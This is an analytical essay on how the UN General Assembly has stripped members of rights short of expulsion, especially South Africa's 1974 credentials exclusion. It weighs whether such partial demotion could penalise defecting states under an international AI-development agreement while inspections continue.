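# Partial demotion in the UN General Assembly: rejected credentials, lost votes and their use in an AI agreement

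## What a UN member can lose without being expelled

Partial demotion means removing some of a state's rights in an international organisation while the state stays a member and keeps its obligations. The best-known examples are from the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly shut out South Africa's delegation in 1974 because of apartheid, but South Africa remained a UN member throughout. The Taliban and Myanmar's military have held their countries' capitals since 2021, but the Assembly has not given them their countries' seats. Members that fall two years behind on their dues lose their vote but keep their other rights.

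An agreement between states to limit dangerous AI development would need a way to punish defecting states, meaning members that break its central obligations. It would also depend on a verification system, meaning the declarations, monitoring and inspections used to check that members comply. Expelling a defecting state would punish it, but would also end the inspections just when the other members most need them. Partial demotion seems to avoid this problem. The UN has decades of experience with it, but the General Assembly has no inspectors of its own, so the comparison is far from exact.

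### Membership, representation, participation and voting

Membership belongs to the state. Under the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that set up the organisation, a state joins by accepting the Charter's obligations, and it stays the same member whatever happens to its government, including a coup.

Representation concerns who may act for a member. In a legal opinion on Myanmar, The World Is Watching (2021) treats membership as governed by Articles 4 to 6 of the Charter and representation as governed by the Assembly's own rules of procedure, as most lawyers would. Who represents a member can therefore be in dispute even when its membership is not. Nobody at the UN disputes that Myanmar is a member, but the ambassador in its seat speaks for the government that the army overthrew.

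Participation means sitting in the hall, speaking and putting forward proposals. It follows from Article 9, under which the Assembly consists of all the members, each with up to five representatives. The Charter separates participation from voting in several places. Article 31, for instance, lets a state that isn't on the Security Council join a Council discussion that specially affects it, without a vote. Under Article 19, members in arrears, meaning those that haven't paid the assessed contributions they owe, lose only their vote in the Assembly and can still sit and speak there.

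Most Assembly resolutions are recommendations, which no state has to follow. But the Assembly also approves the UN's budget, sets each member's share of it, elects the non-permanent members of the Security Council and makes the final decision on admitting new states. A member that loses its vote has no part in these decisions but still has to pay the share of the budget that other members set for it.

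### Suspension, expulsion and the veto

The Charter contains two clauses for punishing a member through its membership, and both need the Security Council and the Assembly to act together.

Article 6 is harsher. It allows the Assembly, on the Council's recommendation, to expel a member that has "persistently violated" the Charter's Principles, which include settling disputes peacefully and not using force against other states. The Charter has no special procedure for readmitting an expelled state, so the state would presumably have to apply under Article 4 like any newcomer, which again requires a Council recommendation and an Assembly decision.

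Under Article 5, the Assembly may suspend a member from "the exercise of the rights and privileges of membership" on the Council's recommendation, but only if the Council has already taken "preventive or enforcement action" against that member, such as sanctions or military force. The Council alone can restore these rights and privileges. The article does not release a suspended state from its obligations, so on its wording the state would still have to pay its dues and carry out the Council's decisions.

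In the Assembly, both measures count as "important questions" under Article 18, so they need two-thirds of the members present and voting, or 129 votes if all 193 members vote. That is difficult but possible to reach against a widely disliked state. These proposals fail in the Security Council, which has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under Article 27, a Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members. The international lawyer McWhinney (1976), in *Credentials of State Delegations to the U.N.*, explains that membership counts as a substantive matter, so the veto applies to it. A permanent member can therefore block the expulsion of an ally even if the other fourteen members vote for it.

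A permanent member of the Security Council has two chances to protect a state from suspension. It can veto the enforcement action that Article 5 requires first, or it can veto the later recommendation to suspend. The Council also decides when to restore a suspended state's rights, so a hostile permanent member could presumably block their return long after everyone else wanted them restored.

A permanent member can also vote against its own suspension. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from certain decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and decisions under Articles 5 and 6 are not among them. This matters for an AI agreement because the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are, both hold a veto. Either could block a penalty against itself that required Security Council approval.

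The UN publishes a running account of how its organs have applied each article of the Charter. The volume covering the 1970s, the United Nations' *Article 5*, records repeated calls to use the article against South Africa but no action by the Council or the Assembly. The United Nations' *Article 5* for the following period records the same result. In the United Nations record of an Assembly meeting on 12 November 1974, a delegate protested at the "triple veto" by which three permanent members had stopped South Africa's expulsion.

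The veto may not be the whole explanation, though. The account of the 1970s also describes a split among the members. Some wanted suspension and eventually expulsion, others warned against such stern sanctions, and a third group avoided taking a position. It is hard to tell how the Assembly would have voted if the Council had ever sent it a recommendation.

States have also lost their part in the Assembly's work without either article being used. The United Nations' *Articles 5 and 6*, a later chapter in the same series, discusses the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, the union of Serbia and Montenegro that remained after the old Yugoslavia broke up. The union took no part in the Assembly's work from 1992 because the other members did not accept that it had automatically inherited the old state's membership.

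### Credentials

The other way to act against a delegation is through its credentials, the document in which a government names the people who will represent the state at a session. Three rules cover credentials, and the United Nations left them unchanged in substance in its September 2025 edition of the Assembly's rules.

Under rule 27, the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister must issue the credentials, which go to the Secretary-General, if possible at least a week before the session opens. When two governments claim to represent the same country, both can submit credentials in the proper form, and rule 27 provides no test for choosing between them.

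Under Rule 28, the Assembly appoints a nine-member Credentials Committee at the start of each session, on the proposal of its President, to examine credentials and "report without delay". The rule reserves no seats, but by long custom China, Russia and the United States always have one each. For the session that opened in September 2026, *U Kyaw Moe Tun must remain Myanmar's Permanent Representative to the United Nations*, by the Myanmar activist Khin Ohmar (2026), lists those three and the Bahamas, Belgium, Benin, Jamaica, Uganda and Vanuatu.

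The committee reports to the Assembly, which decides whether to accept the report. A state's opponents can win much more easily in the Assembly. Credentials are not on Article 18's list of important questions, so a simple majority of those present and voting is enough, or 97 votes if every member votes. The Assembly could choose to require two-thirds instead. The three great powers on the committee can argue and lobby, but they cannot stop the Assembly on their own because the veto exists only in the Security Council. South Africa's opponents took this route in 1974.

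Under Rule 29, a representative whom a member challenges still gets a provisional seat with full rights, and keeps it until the Assembly has received the committee's report and ruled on the objection. An objection alone therefore does not stop a delegation from speaking or voting.

No rule covers what happens if the Assembly then refuses the credentials. One could read rule 29 to mean that the provisional rights end, leaving the delegation with no seat. The state could then no longer sit, speak or vote, and would lose much of what a suspended state loses, without any recommendation from the Council. In 1970 the UN's Legal Counsel, its chief lawyer, described the examination of credentials as a procedural matter, which suggests a much more modest purpose than excluding a state's delegates. Some governments later objected that rejecting South Africa's credentials violated Articles 5 and 6.

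The Assembly often avoids choosing between rival credentials by postponing its judgment, which is called deferral. According to the Credentials Committee's 2024 report, the chair proposed postponing consideration of the credentials of Myanmar and Afghanistan until later in the session, and the committee agreed without a vote. An earlier postponement approved by the Assembly left the current envoys in place, as the Cyprus Mail's *UN shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022) reported. Myanmar's ambassador still has his seat after the latest round, according to Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), a statement of 3 December 2026. The state of Myanmar loses nothing by deferral, but the generals who control the capital cannot send an ambassador of their own.

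### The five measures compared

| Measure | Who decides | Trigger | Rights lost | Duties kept | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion (Article 6) | Security Council recommends, subject to veto; Assembly decides by two-thirds | Persistent violation of the Charter's Principles | All, along with membership | None as a member | No special procedure; presumably a new application under Article 4 |
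| Suspension (Article 5) | Security Council recommends, subject to veto; Assembly decides by two-thirds | Earlier preventive or enforcement action by the Council | Exercise of the rights and privileges of membership | All | Security Council restores the rights, subject to veto |
| Credentials rejection | Assembly, on the Credentials Committee's report, normally by simple majority | Doubt about the document or about the government behind it | Acceptance of the delegation; states dispute whether it must also leave the hall | All | Credentials that the Assembly accepts; the question reopens each session |
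| Deferral | Assembly, on the Credentials Committee's report, in recent practice without a vote | Rival credentials for one seat | None for the state; the claimant outside the seat stays outside | All | Assembly takes up the question again and decides |
| Loss of vote (Article 19) | The Charter sets the threshold; the Assembly can make exceptions | Arrears equal to two full years' contributions | The vote in the General Assembly | All, including the debt | Payment, or the Assembly's permission to vote |

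The column on duties covers legal duties only. The Charter requires members to fulfil their obligations in good faith (Article 2) and to carry out the Security Council's decisions (Article 25), and no measure short of expulsion cancels either duty. Expulsion does, at least as far as the duties come from membership. For non-members, Article 2 provides only that the UN shall ensure they respect its principles "so far as may be necessary" for peace and security, which binds a state much less than a treaty obligation does. A legal text can't settle whether a state will go on honouring its duties after losing its rights.

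How hard it is for a member to regain its rights depends on how it lost them. A member that lost its vote over unpaid dues can usually recover it by paying enough of what it owes, without persuading anyone. A suspended member would need the Security Council to restore its rights, and any of the five permanent members could veto that. A rejected delegation's task is between these two in difficulty, because it can present credentials again every session, but to the same Assembly that rejected them.

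### The argument for demotion in four steps

The case for copying some of this into an AI agreement goes roughly as follows.

1. Rights and inspection duties can be separated. The agreement can take away a defecting state's vote, its seat on committees or other benefits, and its duty to admit inspectors stays in force.
2. The loss hurts. The state cares enough about those rights that losing them is a real penalty, and the prospect of losing them may deter others.
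3. The state stays. Its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it leaves the agreement, still looks worse than remaining as a demoted member.
4. The state can return. If it complies again it gets its rights back, so it has a reason to cooperate even while it is under punishment.

If all four hold, the members can punish a defecting state and keep inspecting it. But the argument needs all four, and the second and third are hard to satisfy together. The easiest way to make a penalty hurt is to take away more rights, and each right taken away leaves the state with less to lose by walking out. If a penalty is so light that no state would ever leave over it, a government may be able to ignore it for years.

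The UN example helps least with the first step. Article 19 of the Charter shows that a clause can remove a right and leave a duty in place, but that duty is mainly to pay. Admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre requires much more cooperation, from a government that has just lost its say in how the inspectors are managed.

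## South Africa's exclusion from the General Assembly, 1970 to 1994

The General Assembly kept South Africa's delegates out of its meetings from November 1974 to June 1994. This is the closest the UN has come to fully testing partial demotion.

The other members had three main complaints about South Africa. Its white minority, less than a fifth of the population, governed under apartheid, a system of racial separation that denied black South Africans the vote. South Africa also occupied neighbouring Namibia, although the UN wanted to lead the territory to independence. And it ignored UN sanctions against Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), where another white minority had seized power.

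### Four years of warnings

In October 1970 Somalia and Nigeria asked the Credentials Committee to examine the South African delegation's credentials urgently. The committee responded with a general report on every delegation's credentials. African states and their allies then proposed an amendment to approve the report except for South Africa's credentials. In the Assembly debate on the morning of 11 November, a supporter of the amendment complained that the South African delegation claimed to speak for more than 15 million non-white people while denying them elementary rights.

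The amendment's supporters were less clear about what would happen to the delegation if they won. In the UN General Assembly's *1901st Plenary Meeting* (1970), the record of that afternoon, Ghana's delegate insisted that rejection was not suspension. He hoped the South Africans would have the decency to leave by themselves, perhaps only for a day or so. Nigeria's delegate also denied that he was asking for suspension. Jamil Baroody of Saudi Arabia, who opposed both apartheid and the amendment, asked the Assembly's President, Edvard Hambro of Norway, whether the South Africans would still be sitting there "as dummies" if the amendment passed, and whether everything they had said in committee would become out of order.

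Hambro replied that adopting the amendment would be a very strong condemnation of South Africa's policies and a solemn warning to its government. He thought that it would not unseat the delegation and that it "will not affect the rights and privileges of membership". The UN's Legal Counsel had just given an opinion that supported this view. Hambro added that this was his understanding, not a ruling, and he doubted that a President had the power to interpret such a resolution in a legally binding way.

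The Assembly then voted 57 to 4, with 27 abstentions, for Mexico's proposal to postpone the decision and look for a compromise. It rejected the credentials on 13 November, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Credentials of representatives to the 25th session of the General Assembly* (1971). Hambro had given his interpretation two days before the vote, although a later President would say he gave it afterwards. Governments that voted for rejection could therefore expect South Africa to keep its seat, and some may have voted yes for that reason.

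The Assembly rejected South Africa's credentials again on 20 December 1971, 8 December 1972 and 5 October 1973 (UN General Assembly, 1974), and once more at a special session in the spring of 1974. The delegation kept its seat each time, even in 1973, when the rejection came near the start of the autumn session. The 1971 and 1972 rejections came when the session was almost over, so they could hardly have made much difference.

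### The failed expulsion

In earlier years the Assembly had rejected South Africa's credentials by amending the Credentials Committee's report. In September 1974 the committee itself rejected them, by 5 votes to 3 with 1 abstention, as its chairman told the UN General Assembly's *2248th Plenary Meeting* (1974) on 30 September.

South Africa's delegate, Pik Botha, said that his foreign minister had signed the delegation's credentials, that the delegation had submitted them on 16 September and that the Secretary-General had found them in order. His opponents hardly disputed this, but they objected to the government that had issued the credentials. India's delegate said that government could not represent a country where 80 per cent of the people had no vote. Senegal had moved to close the debate before Botha spoke, and then proposed limiting each remaining speaker to one minute. After Britain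 and Saudi Arabia objected, Senegal raised the limit to five minutes.

The Assembly then approved the committee's report as resolution 3206, by 98 votes to 23 with 14 abstentions. In resolution 3207, adopted by 125 votes to 1 with 9 abstentions, it asked the Security Council to review the relationship between the UN and South Africa. South Africa cast the one vote against shortly after the Assembly had rejected its credentials, so at that point rejection still had no practical effect.

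Mexico would have preferred an open attempt at suspension under Article 5. Its delegate argued that the Council's earlier arms embargo resolutions already counted as the preventive or enforcement action that the article requires. Senegal replied that the African states had considered naming Article 5 in their draft but decided to leave the Council free to choose.

In the Security Council, Iraq, Kenya, Mauritania and Cameroon asked for South Africa's immediate expulsion. Their draft resolution won ten votes on 30 October, enough to pass, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed it. Austria and Costa Rica abstained. Tunisia's delegate later said that three permanent members had never before cast vetoes at the same time.

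All three governments condemned apartheid but disagreed with the majority about how to influence South Africa. In the UN Security Council's *Eighteen Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1974), Britain's delegate, Ivor Richard, said his government would support expulsion if it believed this would help the situation in South Africa. He expected it to strengthen the hardliners and make it harder to follow up South Africa's recent hints of change, including in Namibia and Southern Rhodesia. The American delegate, John Scali, argued that "History holds no example of a pariah State that reformed itself in exile." New Zealand, which had no vote in the Council, made an argument close to the case for partial demotion. It held that after an expulsion the UN could no longer criticise South Africa for failing in its duties as a member, according to The Press' *N.Z. votes on South Africa's position in U.N* (1974).

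Supporters of expulsion answered that membership had not improved South Africa's behavior. The Philippines' delegate thought thirty years of dialogue was long enough. Iraq's delegate said the UN could readmit South Africa once it was ready to respect the Charter. Kenya's delegate was angry that an alternative had appeared only on the afternoon before the vote, and saw nothing in it the UN had not already tried.

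The record supported the African states' view that criticism in the Assembly had not changed apartheid. But South Africa sounded more conciliatory that autumn. Tunisia's delegate reported that South Africa's prime minister had just given himself six months to change policy radically. The delegate attributed this partly to UN pressure, but also pointed out that the dictatorship in Portugal had fallen that year, which deprived South Africa of its main ally in the region. The threat of expulsion and the loss of Portugal came at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed to the change in tone.

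### Bouteflika's ruling

On the afternoon of 12 November 1974, with South Africa's seats empty, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania, the African states' chairman that month, asked the Assembly what its rejection of the delegation's credentials on 30 September meant for the delegation's status. He called it a serious anomaly that delegates could keep taking part after both the Credentials Committee and the Assembly had rejected their credentials (UN General Assembly, *2281st Plenary Meeting*, 1974). He distinguished this question from expulsion. Article 12 of the Charter limits what the Assembly may recommend on a matter that the Security Council is handling, and Salim argued that the Council was handling South Africa's membership but not its credentials.

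The President was now Abdelaziz Bouteflika, Algeria's foreign minister. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Rule 29 is not clear about what happens to a delegation after the Assembly upholds an objection to it.
2. The Assembly had rejected South Africa's credentials every year since 1970, by growing majorities, and would presumably reject any other delegation that the same government sent.
3. To treat this as only a way of condemning apartheid would betray the Assembly's clearly expressed will.
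4. The Assembly was therefore refusing to let the delegation take part in its work.

Bouteflika left the question of South Africa's membership to the Security Council and limited his interpretation to the Assembly's own rules of procedure. He said that Hambro's earlier opinion had depended on the exact wording of the 1970 amendment, and that different wording might have had different consequences.

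That is the weakest part of the ruling, because the committee's 1974 text also accepted all the credentials except South Africa's, and so its wording gives little reason for a different result. Scali told the UN General Assembly that the September resolution had the same effect as those of earlier years, and that nobody had objected when South Africa went on voting after it. Salim's explanation, that the Assembly had warned South Africa for several years and was not prepared to warn it again, is more convincing.

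Scali challenged the ruling under rule 71. Under that rule, a challenge goes to an immediate vote, and the ruling stands unless a majority of those voting overturns it. At Liberia's suggestion, the members voted on the ruling itself and upheld it by 91 to 22, with 19 abstentions. Uruguay later told the UN Secretariat that it wanted its vote recorded as against the ruling.

This vote is better evidence of what the members wanted than the votes on which Bouteflika relied. Finland had approved the committee's report in September but voted against the ruling, so for Finland at least, rejecting the credentials had not meant shutting out the delegation. El Salvador did the same, having explained in September that voting down the report would have meant refusing almost everyone else's credentials too. Nepal had cited Hambro's reading when it voted for the report, and it now backed the ruling but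 insisted that this was not a suspension. Australia had voted in the Council to expel South Africa, yet it opposed the ruling because it thought credentials were the wrong means.

On 12 November, however, the question was clear. The 91 governments that voted in favour were about two-thirds of the whole membership and four-fifths of those that voted yes or no. So the African states could probably have won the two-thirds majority needed for a formal suspension if the Security Council had recommended one.

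### What South Africa lost and kept

In the Assembly South Africa lost:

- its place in the hall;
- the right to speak, raise questions and make proposals;
- its vote.

It kept:

- its membership;
- its permanent mission in New York, the office through which a state deals with the UN from day to day;
- its access, by invitation and without a vote, to Security Council debates that concerned it;
- its duty to pay the contributions that the Assembly assessed, along with its other Charter duties.

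Legally, this is an almost exact case of partial demotion, because South Africa's obligations stayed in force. While defending South Africa's seat, Scali called on the country to carry out its duties under Article 25 and comply with the Security Council's resolutions on Southern Rhodesia.

### Twenty years outside the hall

South Africa stayed in the UN after the ruling but stopped paying its contributions. The Charter still required it to pay, and the Assembly went on setting its share. But the Charter's standard penalty for falling behind on payments is the loss of the Assembly vote, which South Africa had already lost along with its seat, so the Assembly had very little left with which to make it pay.

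This case counts against the idea that an agreement can remove a state's rights and keep its duties in force, because South Africa stopped performing its duty even though the duty still applied. An AI agreement could face the same problem if it took away at once everything a defecting state valued, because the state would then have nothing more to lose by turning away the inspectors.

South Africa's decision to stay is also weaker evidence than it looks, because membership demanded little of it. It kept its mission and could still put its case in the Security Council, and it no longer paid for either. Staying is a real burden for a state that has to keep admitting inspectors, and South Africa had no comparable obligation to the Assembly.

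The South African government put up with exclusion from the Assembly, though it had already left other organisations. It withdrew from the Commonwealth in 1961. In September 1974, Somalia's delegate told the Assembly that sharp condemnation had forced South Africa out of most of the UN's specialised agencies. "Most" was probably too strong, but by then South Africa had left the agencies for education, food and labour.

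South Africa tried to return in March 1981, when it sent a delegation to a resumed session of the Assembly on Namibia. The Assembly rejected its credentials and shut it out again. The attempt suggests that the seat still had some value to the government, at least when other states were discussing a territory that it controlled. But the government did not offer to give up apartheid to get the seat back. It kept apartheid in place for well over a decade after the ruling, and secretly built nuclear weapons in the same period.

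The exclusion also did not end all cooperation with the UN. In 1988, after long American mediation and at the Security Council's urging, South Africa agreed to let Namibia become independent, and it signed the final agreement at UN headquarters in New York. The next year a UN mission supervised Namibia's elections while South African officials were still running the territory. A government with no seat in the Assembly can evidently still let UN staff in. South Africa did so as part of a settlement that also took Cuban troops out of neighbouring Angola, and their withdrawal mattered far more to it than anything the Assembly could offer.

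### The other pressures on apartheid

South Africa had a democratic government twenty years after it lost its seat in the Assembly. A great deal else happened in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show that the Assembly helped end apartheid.

Some of the pressure on South Africa began before its exclusion. In 1963 the Security Council called on states to stop selling arms to South Africa, and Scali reminded the UN General Assembly that the United States had imposed its own embargo before that. A 1969 United Nations account lists moral, political and material assistance to the oppressed people of South Africa among the measures under discussion.

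The heavier measures came later. The UN Security Council made the arms embargo binding in November 1977, after police killed hundreds of people in the uprising that began in Soweto in 1976. A much longer revolt spread through the black townships from 1984. Foreign banks refused to renew their loans in 1985, and the United States Congress imposed wide economic sanctions in 1986. Trade unions and other opponents made the country steadily harder to govern. The end of the Cold War then greatly weakened the government's argument that it was holding back communism.

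Apartheid did not weaken in the first years after the ruling, before the binding embargo began. This period is the closest there is to a test of the exclusion on its own, and it shows no clear effect on domestic policy. The test is weak, because losing the seat may have helped to mark the government as illegitimate and so made later sanctions easier to agree on. Nobody can know how the 1980s would have gone if South Africa had still been taking part in the Assembly. But the case gives little support to the view that losing a seat there is enough by itself to make a determined government change its central policy.

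The three vetoes are hard to judge for the same reason. Richard and Scali had predicted that South Africa would be easier to influence as a member, and it did eventually reform while still a member. But by then it had been unable to speak in the Assembly for sixteen years, so the Assembly debate that Scali had counted on cannot have persuaded it.

### The return in 1994

South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, legalised the African National Congress, the main liberation movement, in February 1990 and released its leader, Nelson Mandela. Parliament repealed the main apartheid laws in 1991. South Africans of all races voted in April 1994, and Mandela became president in May. On 23 June the Assembly accepted the new government's credentials, and South Africa took its seat again.

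South Africa's return was quick because the Assembly had excluded it by rejecting its credentials. It needed only to send credentials that a majority of the Assembly would accept. After a suspension or an expulsion, it would have needed the Security Council's approval.

For the old government, though, the way back had been almost useless. The 1974 ruling set no conditions for a return, but some delegates did in their speeches. Somalia's delegate wanted the UN to accept only representatives of the majority of South Africans. Tunisia's wanted the government to dismantle the separate territories it had created for black people and to recognise the liberation movements as the country's true representatives. A white government could have met these demands only by giving up power. An AI agreement would normally be meant to bring the same government back into compliance, so it would need to offer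 terms that government could accept while staying in office.

South Africa still owed contributions that had built up over almost twenty years. In December 1995 the Assembly decided that it did not have to pay what it had been charged for the period of its exclusion, because of the exceptional circumstances that apartheid had created. There was a good case for this, since the new government would otherwise have had to pay the debts of a regime that had denied most of its voters any say, for years in which the country had no seat. But if members of another agreement came to expect the same treatment, they would have less reason to keep up their duties while they were being punished.

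## Whether rejecting credentials is suspension by another route

The UN's Legal Counsel raised the legal objection to South Africa's 1974 exclusion four years before it happened. On 11 November 1970, while the Assembly was debating whether to reject South Africa's credentials, he gave its President a three-page opinion, which the UN library lists as the United Nations' *Credentials of representatives to the 25th session of the General Assembly* (1970). He wrote that rejecting valid credentials to keep a state out, when no rival government claimed the seat, would suspend the state "in a manner not foreseen by the Charter" and so would be contrary to the Charter. *On the Degradation of the Constitutional Environment of the United Nations* (1983), an editorial in the American Journal of International Law, quotes this passage and calls the 1974 exclusion "patently unconstitutional".

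The objection goes roughly as follows.

1. A review of credentials asks only whether the right official appointed the people named in them.
2. If the Assembly bars properly appointed delegates because of their government's conduct, and no other government claims the seat, the state loses rights of membership.
3. Apart from the loss of a vote over unpaid dues, the Charter lets the Assembly take away those rights only on the Security Council's recommendation, under Article 5 or 6.
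4. The Council made no such recommendation against South Africa, so the exclusion was unlawful.

Nobody disputes that the Council made no recommendation. Supporters of the exclusion attacked the rest of the argument.

### What the Assembly may check

In the 1970 debate, Britain's delegate, Sir Colin Crowe, called credentials a technical and legal matter and said the only question was whether the documents were in order. Australia's delegate warned that the Assembly would open "a Pandora's box" if it began to reject governments for being unrepresentative. The Charter doesn't require members to be democratic, and many members in 1970 would not have met such a requirement.

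Senegal's delegate replied that rule 28 requires the Credentials Committee to examine credentials and does not limit it to checking their form. He thought the Assembly could fill the gap where the rules were silent. In the same UN General Assembly record, the delegate of the Democratic Republic of the Congo answered the Australian warning by saying that other governments would deny that they were unrepresentative, but South Africa's own official doctrine gave the black majority no voice.

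McWhinney turned these replies into a general theory. He argued that the General Assembly has the power to judge its members' credentials because legislatures normally do, as each house of the United States Congress does, and nothing in the Charter takes that power away. He called the Legal Counsel's position "indefensible" because it confused a state's membership with a particular government's claim to represent it. In his view, a government that shuts most of its people out of politics can have valid papers and still not represent the state.

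The comparison with Congress is limited, because voters can choose someone else if a house turns away a newly elected member. Black South Africans had no way to send another delegation, so nobody sat for their country in the Assembly after 1974.

McWhinney also relied on what he called the UN's settled and unchallenged practice. But in his main examples, China and the Congo, two authorities claimed the same seat and the Assembly had to choose between them. Hungary is a closer parallel, because no rival government presented credentials after the failed uprising of 1956. Other members challenged the Hungarian delegation's credentials for years, yet it kept a provisional seat until 1963. The practice was also challenged. *Excluding Israel from the General Assembly by a Rejection of its Credentials* (Halberstam, 1984) quotes another lawyer, Dan Ciobanu, who found that in every case after 1950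 someone had denied the Assembly's power to look into representation.

The two sides also disagreed about a 1950 resolution in which the Assembly recommended settling disputes over representation in light of the Charter's purposes and the circumstances of each case. McWhinney took this to cover any difficulty about who represents a member. Halberstam pointed out that it applies when more than one authority claims to be the government, and the wording supports her.

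The narrow view of credentials therefore fails when two governments compete for a seat, since both may have valid papers. It is the better reading when only one government claims the seat, though the rules are vague enough for a majority to disagree in good faith.

### What exclusion takes away

South Africa kept its mission in New York and could still speak in the Security Council, which could be taken to mean that it was not really suspended. Halberstam thought this difference existed mostly in theory. She wrote that the Assembly is probably the most important part of the UN for a state outside the Security Council. The Legal Counsel's objection also applies when a state loses only some of its rights, because taking part in the Assembly's meetings is itself one of the rights of membership.

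Bouteflika's ruling covered any delegation the same government sent, which rules out another possible reply, that the Assembly had turned away only certain people and the state could send others. Senegal's delegate had been just as frank in 1970, when he said that he was not asking for South Africa's suspension, but that its representatives would lose their part in debates and votes for the rest of the session.

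Ciobanu took a position in between, according to *On the Degradation of the Constitutional Environment of the United Nations*. He thought the Assembly had validly rejected the credentials in September 1974 but had no right to treat this in November as a ban on taking part. This is close to the view of the Legal Counsel, who objected to rejecting credentials for the purpose of exclusion. Under Ciobanu's view, the Assembly could have formally condemned a government but could not have stopped it from taking part.

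In *Correspondence* (1984), an exchange of letters with Halberstam, McWhinney suggested that a rejection could be temporary and that the UN could let South Africa back in "on good behavior" in return for real political reform. That would have given South Africa's government a reason to reform in stages, which the 1974 ruling did not. But a loss of rights that ends when a government behaves better is very hard to distinguish from a suspension.

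### The Charter's penalties and the veto

Halberstam argued that the Charter already contains a complete scale of penalties: expulsion, suspension and the loss of a vote. The Charter specifies when each penalty applies and who may impose it. She reasoned that if the drafters had wanted exclusion from the Assembly to be a fourth penalty, they would have specified the same things for it.

She also relied on the International Court of Justice's 1950 advisory opinion that the Assembly could not admit a new member without a favourable recommendation from the Security Council. McWhinney conceded that after this opinion the Assembly probably could not override a veto on membership. He sympathised more with the dissenting judge Alejandro Alvarez, who thought that a permanent member could abuse its veto and that the Assembly could decide whether it had.

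The moral case against the veto is strong, because three governments had used it to protect a state that a large majority thought was persistently violating the Charter. McWhinney added that Western states had themselves gone round the veto in 1950, when they expected the Soviet Union to block action over Korea and had the Assembly claim the power to step in. They therefore had weak grounds to complain when African states looked for a way round Western vetoes.

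Halberstam replied in the *Correspondence* that the drafters gave the permanent members a veto precisely so that they could obstruct the majority. The great powers would probably not have ratified the Charter otherwise. She warned that if an institution ignores its limits, states will be more reluctant to create others like it. She also doubted that an Assembly vote was much of a democratic standard, since a country of a few thousand people has the same vote as one of several hundred million, and most members at the time had no freely elected government.

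I don't think the moral case gets round this answer.

 It is a good reason to change the Charter, but it does not show that the Charter already lets the Assembly act alone.

The Legal Counsel's objection is therefore a fairly strong argument against the exclusion of South Africa, though no court ever ruled on the question and some lawyers, including McWhinney, thought the exclusion lawful. Opponents of the exclusion did not come to accept it with time. When the Assembly shut South Africa out again in March 1981, the ten members of the European Community, the Nordic countries and the United States objected.

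Their objections changed little in practice. Rüdiger von Wechmar of West Germany had called the 1974 ruling a "dangerous precedent" on his government's behalf. Yet as the Assembly's President in 1981, he refused to let anyone ask to take part in the debate until the Credentials Committee had reported. This seemed to conflict with rule 29, which gives a challenged delegation a provisional seat.

### Israel's credentials in 1982

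In October 1982 Iran tried to use the same method against Israel, a month after the International Atomic Energy Agency had rejected Israel's credentials. The American Secretary of State, George Shultz, had already announced that if the Assembly excluded Israel, the United States would leave the Assembly and withhold its payments to the UN "until Israel's right to participate is restored", according to *Arens*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report on the Israeli ambassador's reaction.

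The United States paid more than a quarter of the UN's budget. Iran said it did not believe the threat and that it and Libya would make up any missing money. Most other Muslim countries had dropped the campaign for the time being, but Iran proposed an amendment to reject Israel's credentials. Finland moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 74 votes to 9, with 31 abstentions, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *UN Assembly Votes to Approve Israel's Credentials*. The Assembly then approved the credentials of Israel and 89 other members.

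The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel, Kampuchea survive UN moves to oust them* (1982) reports that the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, saw the vote as a sign of new moderation among third-world countries. Halberstam pointed to less flattering explanations: the American threat, doubts that the amendment would have passed, and some Arab governments' worries about their image.

Opposition to Israel was also wider than the nine votes indicate. Most Arab states abstained, and Yemen's delegate said afterwards that the Arab states had been meeting elsewhere during the vote. Forty-three members signed a letter of reservation about Israel's credentials. When Iran and Libya tried again in 1983, the motion to take no action passed by 79 to 43, with 19 abstentions. The Nordic countries were still proposing such motions in 1987, when one passed by 80 to 39, with 10 abstentions, according to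 the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Bid to Reject Israel Blocked*.

The Assembly voted to take no action on the proposal to reject Israel's credentials, so it never ruled on whether it could lawfully exclude Israel. The law favoured Israel even on McWhinney's theory, because he let the Assembly judge only whether a government represents its people and thought other breaches of the Charter belonged under suspension and expulsion. But the law had not helped South Africa much. The clearest difference in how opponents of exclusion responded is that in 1974 they only protested, while in 1982 the United States threatened to withdraw its funding.

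Iran's defeat did not stop others from invoking the precedent. In a United Nations record from 1986, a speaker called the Israeli and South African governments identical and asked the Assembly to reject Israel's credentials as it had rejected South Africa's. Australia's warning about Pandora's box was at least half right, since other states tried to reuse the method, though they failed.

### Yugoslavia in 1992

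The Assembly barred Yugoslavia with the Security Council's agreement, so nobody could object that it had bypassed the veto. Serbia and Montenegro, as the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, claimed the old federation's UN membership. The Council recommended that the new federation apply for membership as a new state and take no part in the Assembly's work. On 22 September the Assembly agreed in resolution 47/1, the UN General Assembly's *Recommendation of the Security Council of 19 September 1992* (1992), by 127 votes to 6 with 26 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly voting record.

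Bosnia and Croatia soon asked what this meant. The Legal Counsel replied on 29 September that the resolution "neither terminates nor suspends Yugoslavia's membership". His letter, in the United Nations text, set out some odd consequences:

- Yugoslavia's seat and nameplate stayed in the Assembly, but the new federation's representatives could not sit behind the sign.
- Its missions could go on working, and could receive and circulate documents.
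- The flag of the old Yugoslavia would keep flying at UN headquarters.

The Legal Counsel also explained why the Assembly had used neither Article 5 nor Article 6. He wrote in his letter, included in the United Nations' *Adoption of the Agenda and Organization of Work* (1992), that the Charter did not provide for the break-up of a member whose successors could not agree on who inherited its membership.

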